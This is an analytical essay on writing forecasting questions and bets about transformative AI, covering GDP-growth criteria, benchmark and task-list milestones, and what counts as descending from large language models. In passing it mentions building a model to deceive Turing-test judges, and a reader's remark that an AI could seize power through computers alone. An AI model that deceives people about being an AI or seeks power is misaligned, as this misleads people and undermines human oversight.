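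After the tournament, the organisers asked participants about "transformative AI", which they defined by the same GDP test. The median expert gave it a 16% chance by 2070, but in the same survey the median expert gave 15% growth a 10% chance by 2100. These answers are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters' answers, 3.8% and 3%, were inconsistent in the same way, but by a smaller margin.

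Participants in this follow-up survey had no reward for accuracy, so they may have answered hastily. Still, the name "transformative AI" seems to have made them think of something more likely than 15% growth, even though they could see the definition. A forecasting question that uses a growth rule would be better without the name.

Metaculus users also seem to regard the two as different events. *When will we have transformative AI?* (Aldred and Barnett, 2023) had a combined estimate of May 2040 on 26 February 2026, with 169 people forecasting, according to a copy saved by Longterm Wiki. The estimate was February 2044 when 164 people had taken part. In the same copy, the estimate for the first year in which world GDP exceeds 130% of its previous peak is October 2059, nearly two decades after transformative AI. Fewer people had answered the GDP question, and some of their forecasts could be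 years old, but differences in who took part probably don't fully explain such a large gap.

### Rapid AI progress with 3.5% growth

Someone can expect AI to outperform humans at most work and still expect growth to stay far below 15%. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that many economists hold roughly this view.

The survey ran between October 2025 and February 2026 and included 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete it. They forecast American GDP growth as they expected it to be, and then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

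In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It completes years of research in months or even days and outperforms every freelance software engineer. Robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people. The instructions to respondents also included a reminder that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing businesses could delay its use.

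The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth for 2045–2049. Karger and colleagues grouped the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". The last column gives the median 10th and 90th percentiles.

| Group | Growth expected overall | Growth given rapid progress | Range given rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
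| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Under a 15% rule, a world with these machines and 3.5% growth counts as a "no". Whether that is a mistake depends on what the person asking wanted to know. The economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050 in this scenario. They attributed about half of that decline, roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. By Clancy's measure, 3.5% growth would already be a larger acceleration than the industrial revolution's.

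The survey doesn't give the probability of a 15% year because its forecasts are averages over five years. An average of 7% could include one year at 15% if growth in the other four averaged about 5%. Growth could also peak in the 2030s, which the survey didn't cover. The economists were a somewhat unusual group. The researchers invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and only two of the 69 economists came from the list of well-known names. However, weighting the answers to correct for experience and location made little difference.

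Medians also hide outliers. One of the superforecasters, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, forecast growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, with a 10% chance that it would be below 11%.

According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts came from disagreement about how capable AI would become. Most came from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy. A question about growth would therefore mostly show who was right about economics, and would do less to settle an argument about AI itself.

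### Whether bottlenecks would hold growth down

The main reason to expect slow growth despite very capable AI is that the tasks machines can't do will limit the value of the tasks they can do. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese edition of his article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. He expects the remaining human tasks to delay AI's effects, perhaps for decades, but not prevent them. If AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, he thinks growth could exceed 5% a year.

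The 15% rule is mostly a test of how quickly automation happens. Suppose every product requires a fixed mix of tasks, AI does some of them at no cost, and the workers it displaces move immediately to the others. If AI takes over half the tasks, twice as many people can work on each of the rest, so output doubles. If this happens evenly over ten years, output grows by about 7% a year, and no year satisfies the rule even though AI has taken over half of all work. To satisfy it, AI would have to take over about 13% of the remaining human tasks within one year.

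Moll, who has $40,000 at stake, argues with Alex Imas that explosive growth needs several other things to go right as well. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, list five conditions, all of which have to hold:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces.
- Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to make it.
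- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The condition about spending matters because statisticians calculating real GDP weight each product's growth roughly by its share of spending. If a product accounts for 5% of spending and its output doubles, GDP rises by about 5%. If the product then becomes so cheap that it accounts for only 1% of spending, the next doubling adds about 1%. So as AI gets better at making something, that product may contribute less to growth, while haircuts, housing and care take up a larger share of spending.

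Laws can create bottlenecks too. If a doctor has to approve every diagnosis, the number of doctors limits the number of diagnoses, however good the software is.

Moll and Imas are "extremely bullish" about what AI will be able to do, but they consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. Even that would be fast, since an economy growing 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years.

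People who expect explosive growth reply that bottlenecks matter less than economists think. They argue that a human workforce takes a generation to grow, whereas companies can build more chips and run more copies of an AI system. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a model that includes bottlenecks between tasks and still produces growth above 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to automate about 50–70% of tasks. When Potlogea and Ho added investor uncertainty, weaker incentives for AI research and an assumption that displaced workers never move to other tasks, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and it became explosive around full automation.

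These results are a good reason not to dismiss 15% growth, but they don't justify expecting it by 2033. With the extra obstacles included, an economy in which AI does 40% of the work still falls short of the threshold. Potlogea and Ho's default model predicted that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027, which they themselves thought extremely unlikely. The model also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate plan. They conclude that confident predictions in either direction are unjustified.

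The two sides agree on more of the theory than one might expect. Moll and Imas say that even an undergraduate growth model can produce explosive growth from innocuous-looking numbers. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 only in the "extreme" scenario, in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) similarly describes another recent model in which growth passes 20% under some assumptions and continues as usual under others. Most of the disagreement is about which assumptions to use, and a model can't settle that.

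Forecasters outside economics often consider explosive growth much more likely than economists do. In Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed…* (2020), users gave a 58% chance that world GDP would grow by 30% or more in at least one of the 15 years after that development.

### What GDP leaves out

AI could also improve people's lives in ways that GDP barely measures. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* gives the example of phones, which came to have thousands of times the processing power and memory of the biggest computers of the 1960s, while the share of GDP from telecommunications hardly changed. Similarly, if an AI tutor costs almost nothing, GDP will include almost nothing for it, even if it teaches as well as an expensive human tutor.

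The same article describes the opposite case, in which businesses use a lot of AI without making anyone better off. If every marketing department uses AI to write more persuasive advertisements, the advertisements may only cancel each other out. A measure of AI use by businesses would make this look like progress, so GDP has an advantage here.

Timing is another problem. Steam power and electricity were slow to show up in official statistics, and the economist Diane Coyle pointed out in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) that even then the measured gains in income were surprisingly modest. Yet almost everyone would agree that both technologies changed a great deal. A rule requiring 15% growth in one year would have missed them both, along with the industrial revolution.

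A growth question would also give the wrong answer after a catastrophe. If AI killed most people, or caused a war that halved output, the answer would be "no", though the change would be larger than the industrial revolution. Some economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues mentioned such outcomes as reasons for uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of that survey, adds that some respondents who expected the fastest growth doubted whether American GDP would still be a relevant measure in a radically changed world. They weren't sure that GDP would include an economy expanding into space, or that there would still be a United States. A question writer can ask about catastrophe separately to distinguish it from an ordinary decade, which would also produce a "no" on growth.

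### Growth from other causes

The bet's criterion doesn't require AI to have caused the growth, although the bet's title includes "AI-driven". If fusion power or a war economy produced 15% growth in a year, MacAskill's side would win. US real GDP grew by nearly 19% in 1942, as the country armed for war. Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved assets there on paper. Using a large economy, or the whole world, makes such an accounting distortion much less likely.

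The AI industry could also raise growth before its products transform anything. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the AI that later runs there proves disappointing.

A question writer could require that AI "caused" the growth, but people would dispute whether it had, as they do with software and the growth of recent decades. The bettors avoided this by setting the threshold so high that AI is the only likely way to reach it before 2034. A threshold of 5% would include many more of the transformations that economists consider plausible, but the American economy grew by more than 5% in several years of the twentieth century without AI.

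No single threshold fits everyone's prediction, either. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30% or more, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Suppose American output per head grows by 12% in 2032 and more slowly in every other year. Amodei would have been right, and Moll would have been wrong to call growth above 10% extremely unlikely, but Moll would still collect $10,000 from MacAskill. Asking for separate probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15% and 30% growth would reveal this mismatch without requiring more data.

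## Using tests and task lists as the criterion

A question writer can test predictions about AI systems themselves, rather than the economy, by asking whether a system will pass a named test or complete a list of tasks by the deadline. AI researchers already maintain many standard tests, called benchmarks, with published scoring rules, and developers often report scores on the day they release a model.

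Forecasters have already made some instructive mistakes using tests this way. A Metaculus question from 2020 seems to be unresolved because nobody has yet had an AI system play a video game. In a bet from 2022, the milestones turned out to be much easier to reach than the event they were meant to indicate. A bet from 2024 runs until the end of 2027, and its outcome could depend on what "bug-free" means.

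### Waiting for Montezuma's Revenge

About 1,700 people have forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The rules require a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots.
- Answer Winograd schemas about as well as people do. These are sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the reader has to decide what "it" is.
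- Beat three quarters of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from what appears on the screen, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted that only the Atari game was left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, but the question requires a single model to pass them all. A newer model probably could, but someone still has to check. The limit on SAT exams is harder to verify. Developers train on enormous amounts of text from the web and rarely disclose exactly what was in it, so outsiders can't confirm that a model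 has seen fewer than ten exams.

Specialised programs have long been able to play the game, but the question requires a single system so that nobody can combine separate programs and call the result general. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the question has been settled in spirit since 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3 and DeepMind released Agent57, a program that learned to play Atari games. Neither met the requirement, because GPT-3 couldn't play Atari games and Agent57 couldn't hold a conversation.

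General-purpose models have since become good at games too. Cotra (2026), in *Hurtling through 2026*, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and that another Anthropic model, Fable, finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. It would be surprising if the best models still couldn't manage Montezuma's Revenge. But to settle the question, someone has to connect a model to the game, count the hours and publish the result, which brings little money or recognition. Metaculus would also have to decide whether a model that has read guides to the game can still "learn" it from the screen.

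In September 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 16 April 2027. By June 2026, the month in which Fable finished its Pokémon game, the median had moved fourteen months later, to 23 June 2028. Forecasters also gave a one-in-four chance that the question would stay open beyond March 2032. These forecasts make more sense as predictions of whether anyone will run the test and whether Metaculus will accept the result, because they are hard to defend as predictions of what AI will be able to do. Some users, though, may not have updated their forecasts.

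A question that requires several things to happen depends mostly on the least likely of them. Suppose someone gives the Turing test and the Winograd schemas a probability of 0.95 each by some deadline, the SAT 0.9 and the game 0.6. If the four are independent, the probability of all of them is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.49

Each condition is more likely than not to be met, but the probability of meeting all four is only about one half. Making the Turing test certain would raise it only to 0.51, whereas raising the probability for the game to 0.9 would raise it to 0.73. The conditions aren't actually independent, because a better model tends to do better at everything. But however closely they are linked, the probability of meeting all four can't exceed the 0.6 for the game. Anyone writing such a question should therefore spend the most time on the condition that interests them least, because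 it may be the one nobody bothers to test.

The Turing test condition has a different problem, because it refers to the Loebner contest, which last took place in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) depended on the contest directly. It attracted five forecasters, whose median was July 2031, and resolved as "Ambiguous", so they learned nothing about their accuracy even though chatbots improved enormously while the question was open. The question about weakly general AI can still be resolved because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but somebody at Metaculus may have to guess what the contest's judges would have accepted.

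Developers also train their models to admit that they are AI and to refuse dangerous requests. A judge could identify most of them by asking how to make a chemical weapon and checking for a refusal. A very capable model might therefore fail a Turing test until someone built a version of it to deceive people.

### A model car and a long conversation

Metaculus has a harder question about "general" AI, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has a copy of it from February 2026. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to identify the machine and participants can send images and audio as well as text. It must average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and solve programming problems at the first attempt. It must also be able to control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

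In June 2026 the median for this question was February 2033, more than four years later than for weakly general AI. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which shows an expected date in 2036. The two forecasts could still be consistent, because Manifold shows an average, and a small chance of a very late date raises an average much more than a median.

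The robot condition suits people who think that general intelligence includes manual skill. For others, it could delay the answer by years, because AI could take over most office work and run its own research before any robot had built the car. The remaining conditions could be met too early, because they consist only of exams and a two-hour conversation. A system could pass them all and still be unable to do a job in which one project takes months.

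To "reliably pass" a Turing test is also a vague criterion. Matthew Barnett, who has written several of Metaculus's AI questions, drafted a more exact version in which the judges and the human participants all have expert knowledge of how AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. Suppose each judge sees five humans and one AI and names one of the six as the machine. The AI passes if at least half of the judges name a human. Judges guessing at random would name a human five times out of six, or about 83% of the time, so an AI can pass while being noticeably less convincing than a person. That may be a sensible threshold, but a forecaster has to do the arithmetic to see what it requires.

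### Seven milestones, conceded early

Barnett also took part in one of the best-known bets on AI progress. In April 2022 somebody argued on the forum LessWrong that there was a greater than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied by offering to bet that no more than one of these seven things would happen before 2026:

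- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU.
- A laboratory trains a single model using more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.
- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).
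- A robot loads and unloads a dishwasher nearly as fast as a person, with an error rate below 1%.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

One person accepted the offer at even odds, with $500 on each side. Another accepted a version with a deadline of 2030. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, less than a year after making the offer, and Tamay Besiroglu followed on 23 December. Barnett thought he was very likely to lose, but that he had not strictly lost yet. The IMO milestone was met before the deadline. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think achieved a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 in 2025.

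Barnett then reviewed the milestones and concluded that he had reasoned badly about almost all of them. MATH is the clearest case. When he and Besiroglu wrote the bet, the best score was 6.9%, and people described the problems as competition-level. In June 2022 a Google model scored over 50%. Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many were routine exercises, some simple enough for the website Wolfram Alpha to solve. He later estimated that about 80% needed no real mathematical insight. The 6.9% had come from GPT-2, already an old and small model. The researchers had given it extra training for the test but hadn't done the same with any larger model, so Barnett no longer found the low score surprising.

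He had missed similar things in other milestones. A DeepMind paper showed that incorrect programs could pass all the checks in APPS. The computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months. If that trend lasted another three and a half years, there would be seven more doublings, a 128-fold increase, and he and Besiroglu would lose on that milestone. For driving, he had wanted something like human performance, but most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, and he hadn't worked out what an ordinary driver's record looks like. Only the dishwasher milestone still seemed about right to him.

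He may have been too hard on himself about MMLU. He pointed out that guessing gives 25%, so 80% in a subject needn't mean great competence. A reader replied that untrained people average about 35% and experts about 90%. Scoring 80% in every subject would be remarkable for a person, since few people know both law and physics, but it is less remarkable for a model trained on text about everything.

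The form of the bet made these errors more costly. Barnett and Besiroglu would lose if any two of the seven milestones fell, so the easiest two mattered most. Even if every milestone had only a 0.2 chance and all were independent, the chance of two or more would be

1 − 0.8⁷ − 7 × 0.2 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.42

In the Metaculus questions one hard condition can hold everything up, and here two easy ones were enough to decide the bet.

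Barnett lost the bet but still didn't think the world was about to change. He said that over two years his median date for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming the human condition. The two dates were still 22 years apart, although he thought the transformation could well come in the 2030s.

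He originally argued for the milestones on the grounds that they would be trivial for an AGI. If so, a system that failed them would not be an AGI, but one that passed them might not be either. Some readers rejected the idea that failing the milestones would rule out an AGI. One objected that an AI could seize power through computers alone and never learn to wash dishes. The person whose post had prompted the bet thought an AI might become extraordinarily good at writing software while still being poor at driving.

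Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect the same scores and a much later date because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to progress toward human-level AI. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Mechanize, the company that Barnett and Besiroglu later founded with Ege Erdil. The two sides could bet on benchmark scores for years without resolving much of their disagreement.

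### Eight tasks out of ten

A list of harder tasks might avoid this problem. In June 2022 Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) published a list of five as terms for a bet with Elon Musk about AGI, including understanding a novel and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Gary Marcus later extended the list, and in December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, left out cooking and other physical work, so that the result wouldn't depend on robots. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027:

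1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about plot, characters and motives.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
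6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 also have to involve little or no human help. The loser donates to a charity that the winner chooses. Marcus gives $2,000 if he loses, and Brundage gives $20,000 if he does.

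The terms deal with several of the faults in the older questions. Marcus and Brundage count a task if it is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so Brundage doesn't lose a task just because no company saw a market for it. People may adapt a system to each task, but ten completely separate systems don't qualify. A panel of judges with broad discretion will apply the terms.

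Marcus and Brundage define the task on mathematical proofs most exactly. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the original wording because a proof may rely on hundreds of pages of earlier work that nobody has translated for a computer. After he discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had devised the task, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics or on a small number of extra pages. The system now has to succeed on all 20 papers, drawn from different areas. They listed the number of extra pages as "TBA".

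Requiring success on all 20 papers is very strict. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers has only a 36% chance of passing, and an even chance requires a success rate of about 96.6%, so a system that mathematicians would consider extremely useful could easily fail.

### How the ten tasks stood in late 2026

Marcus predicted at the start of 2025 that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. Taylor judged him right in *2025 in AI predictions*, but thought AI could perhaps do the reading task. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in January 2025. According to the AGI Society, Marcus was still citing the list in September 2026, when he rejected Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived.

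The evidence is strongest for proofs. Within days of Huang's claim, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, an unreleased model generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that in November AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. Translating an ordinary published proof ought to be easier than either. But these are successes that companies chose to announce. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained in October that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its failure rate, which we would need to know to judge whether a model could pass a test that allows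 no failures in 20 attempts.

The same results bear on scientific discovery, where the wording matters more. The Riemann hypothesis is clearly important enough, but a judge might doubt that a proof of it is a "scientific" discovery or that it shifts a paradigm. VentureBeat also reported that human researchers still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies. If the judges count that as more than a little human involvement, this result wouldn't qualify.

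For games, Pokémon is weaker evidence than it looks, because the games are old and the web is full of guides to them. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are more relevant, because that test's puzzle environments are unfamiliar and come without instructions. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. But Cotra found that AI agents playing the card game Slay the Spire 2, using software built specially for it, won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. The task requires only "the basics", so AI probably passes, though the phrase "almost any" leaves room for dispute.

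Whether AI passes the tasks involving novels, films, obituaries and legal briefs probably depends more on somebody arranging a test than on further progress in AI. Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030. The allowance of ten person-weeks helps Brundage a good deal on briefs and obituaries. A small team could build software that looks up every case, name and date before the system submits its work, so a model that sometimes invents things could still pass.

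Books and screenplays look much further off. Cotra forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would probably be able to turn a one-paragraph prompt into a simple interactive story as good as the worst ones people buy. In August she thought AI could probably already do this, although she suspected that the makers of existing examples had understated how much of the work people did. Such a story would still be far below the standard of a Pulitzer winner. A prize-worthy novel may also be harder to recognise than a proof, since real prize juries often disagree.

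The code task could be judged either way, depending on what "bug-free" means. Even excellent human engineers write large programs that contain bugs. For a 10,000-line program to have a 90% chance of containing none, its author would have to average fewer than one bug per 95,000 lines. If the judges take "bug-free" literally, there may be no human or machine that can do this reliably. If they only require a program to pass a thorough set of checks, AI may well manage it before the end of 2027.

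The chance of AI completing at least eight of the ten tasks depends on whether the tasks are independent. Suppose that films, novels, obituaries, games, briefs and proofs have a 0.9 chance each, and code, books, screenplays and discoveries 0.3 each. If all ten are independent, the chance of eight or more is 22%. If a single factor, such as the overall pace of AI progress, determines all ten results, the chance is 30%, because progress is either fast enough for all ten tasks (30%), fast enough for only the six easier ones (60%), or too slow for any (10%).

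If the judges announce that they will read "bug-free" loosely, the probability that AI passes the coding task also rises to 0.9. With independent tasks, Brundage's chance of winning then rises from 22% to 40%, without any change in what AI can do. With a single common factor, it stays at 30%, because he would have seven tasks and still need one of the hard three. A forecaster therefore has to consider how the tasks are related to know whether the dispute over the word matters.

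Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, which seems right, but failure would prove little. As one reader pointed out, hardly any human can write at the level of a Pulitzer or an Oscar, let alone win a Nobel. AI could replace most office workers in 2027 and Marcus could still win the bet because its novels weren't good enough. A system could therefore fail these tasks and still be an AGI. The Barnett–Besiroglu milestones have the opposite problem, since an AGI should be able to reach them but lesser systems might too.

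### Writing a test that somebody will run

The feasibility rule in the Marcus–Brundage bet protects Brundage from losing over tasks that nobody has tried, but it leaves the judges to decide what a system could have done. They could run the tests to find out, but the full allowance for ten tasks is $10 million of computing, and the two men have staked $22,000 between them. A smaller test that both sides can afford would be more practical, with the money set aside and the test date fixed at the start. If an outside organisation runs the test, the question should also specify a replacement in case the test is discontinued, as the Loebner Prize was.

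A forecast that says "reliably" should specify a number of trials and a permitted number of failures. To be 95% confident that a dishwashing robot fails less than 1% of the time, we need about 300 runs in a row without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. To be equally confident that a car makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, we need about 300,000 miles without one. A single video shows that something is possible, which is enough for some questions, but it can't show an error rate.

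Specialised systems are harder to rule out, since a general model with special software can amount to the same thing. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended so much on the setup that a question with a 90% threshold would have resolved yes under one setup and no under the other. The rules should also specify whether one system has to do everything. According to OpenAI, one model produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof and another checked it. The AGI Society pointed out that several systems together may be able to do things that none of them can do alone.

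Developers have a strong incentive to train for well-known benchmarks. Sometimes the questions end up in the training data, so Barnett and Besiroglu excluded any result where that had happened. Developers can also train on thousands of similar questions without breaking any rule, and the score may then rise much faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. Marcus wrote that OpenAI's mathematics could be a step towards AGI, or just a clever use of synthetic training data in a field where a computer can check the answers, without any wider ability. Even ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, cautions against treating a near-perfect score on it as proof of AGI.

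One remedy is to choose a criterion that more closely resembles what the forecast is about. In March 2025 Besiroglu bet Litt that within five years AI would be able to produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, for no more than $100,000 each. Training an AI to pass that test is not much different from training it to do mathematical research. Litt conceded in 2026, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported that August. Within days of that report, Cotra decided it was still unclear whether her own similar forecast about a journal paper had come true. Besiroglu's bet had a clear result mainly because Litt was willing to say that he had lost.

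Another problem with a ten-year question is that today's tests will probably be useless by 2036. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities tracked for METR were also getting harder to measure. Once the best models complete nearly every task in a set, the set can no longer show how good they are. A question writer can avoid this by fixing the procedure now and choosing the tasks later. For example, the rules could have judges in 2036 randomly draw 200 jobs that clients paid remote freelancers to do that year, and give each one to both an AI system and a person. Developers can't memorise jobs that don't exist yet, and if they train their systems for everything that clients might pay for, the systems will have acquired the ability the question is about. The drawback is that somebody has to pay 200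 people to do the work again.

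## Deciding what counts as descending from large language models

Giving a machine 200 freelance jobs in 2036 could show that it does people's work, but not whether it descended from large language models. Many people who argue about language models care about that as much as the date. A forecast that transformative AI will come from these models therefore needs its own rule for what counts as descent.

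Rafael Harth, who writes on the forum LessWrong, tried to make such a forecast in February 2024. He wrote that language models such as GPT-4 were not AGIs, that scaled-up versions would not be either, and that the technology "may not even be incorporated" into whatever people eventually call AGI. A reader then asked him to define nearly all of his terms.

The reader asked whether language models included other designs, such as recurrent networks and state-space models, which process text without the transformer's attention mechanism. Harth said they did, and he was also willing to count Sora, a video generator. He refused to count everything that learns from language by statistical prediction, because that would allow almost any design. He would claim full points if future AGIs handled language without any neural network, but he admitted that if they did use neural networks, people could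 debate how much they had in common with current models.

The reader also asked whether "scaled up" covered better algorithms and training data, or only bigger versions of the same thing. Harth was most confident that size alone wouldn't be enough, but he also meant to include known techniques. He suggested reading his claim as "AGI will require new breakthroughs", and conceded that this was imprecise. By "may" he meant a significant probability, possibly below 50%, so the part of his prediction about incorporation could hardly turn out wrong.

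Suppose AGI arrives in 2033 as a GPT-style model with a new kind of memory. Harth could say that the memory was the breakthrough he had predicted, while his critics could say that the system is obviously a language model with a better memory. Neither argument would settle whether the system counts as descending from large language models.

### Six possible criteria

People who write questions for Manifold and Metaculus have also had to decide what counts as descending from large language models, and they have used at least six different definitions.

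The most common criterion is the network's architecture, or design. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a system as a transformer if attention performs "the majority of its inter-token information mixing", the process by which one part of the input influences another. In a hybrid design, attention must account for more than half of the mixing, measured by the number of weights in the relevant layers. State-space models don't qualify.

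Alternatives to attention exist mainly because attention needs so much computation and memory. It compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 320 gigabytes of memory to keep track of a million tokens. A state-space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token.

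This sounds like a clean distinction, but Manifold's rule also counts "linear attention", a cheaper variant, as attention. For each token *s*, the network computes a key *k* and a value *v*, which are lists of numbers. For the current token *t* it also computes a query *q*. The output is a sum over the tokens so far, in which each value counts in proportion to how well its key matches the query:

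*y*ₜ = Σ (*q*ₜ · *k*ₛ) *v*ₛ, for all *s* ≤ *t*

The network can get exactly the same output without looking back at all, by keeping a running total *S*:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ and *y*ₜ = *S*ₜ*q*ₜ

*S* is now a fixed-size summary that the network updates with each token. Multiplying *S*ₜ₋₁ by a number slightly below 1, so that old information fades, gives a simple state-space model. Under Manifold's rule, that one change can mean the model no longer counts as a transformer.

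A training criterion avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's design. Manifold's *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters* defines a language model partly as one "whose main pre-training objective is next-token prediction", which is close to the ordinary meaning of the term. But developers can also turn images, sounds and robot movements into tokens, so a network trained only to predict a robot arm's next movement would also meet this criterion.

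The same question also requires one or more transformer-based language models to make up at least 75% of the parameters in the most capable general-purpose system at the end of 2029. This numerical threshold can give strange results. If a language model with 400 billion parameters did all the planning and worked with vision and control networks that had 150 billion between them, its share would be 73% and the answer would be no.

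The rule can also overstate a language model's share, because many language models use a "mixture of experts". As Raschka explains in a comparison of openly available models, developers replace one block of the network with several parallel ones, called experts. Only a few experts process each token, but Manifold's rule counts the parameters in all of them. Suppose a language model has a trillion parameters and uses 50 billion at a time, alongside other networks that use all of their 200 billion. The rule puts the language model's share at 83%, although it supplies only a fifth of the parameters in use at any moment.

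Lineage is a looser criterion. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) asked about "transformer derived" designs, and forecasters gave a 94% chance of yes shortly before it closed in December 2025. A system can inherit weights, code or only a method, and a rule has to specify which of these count. Requiring inherited weights is the strictest version and probably the easiest to check from a developer's records. If an inherited method were enough, almost any neural network of the 2030s would qualify.

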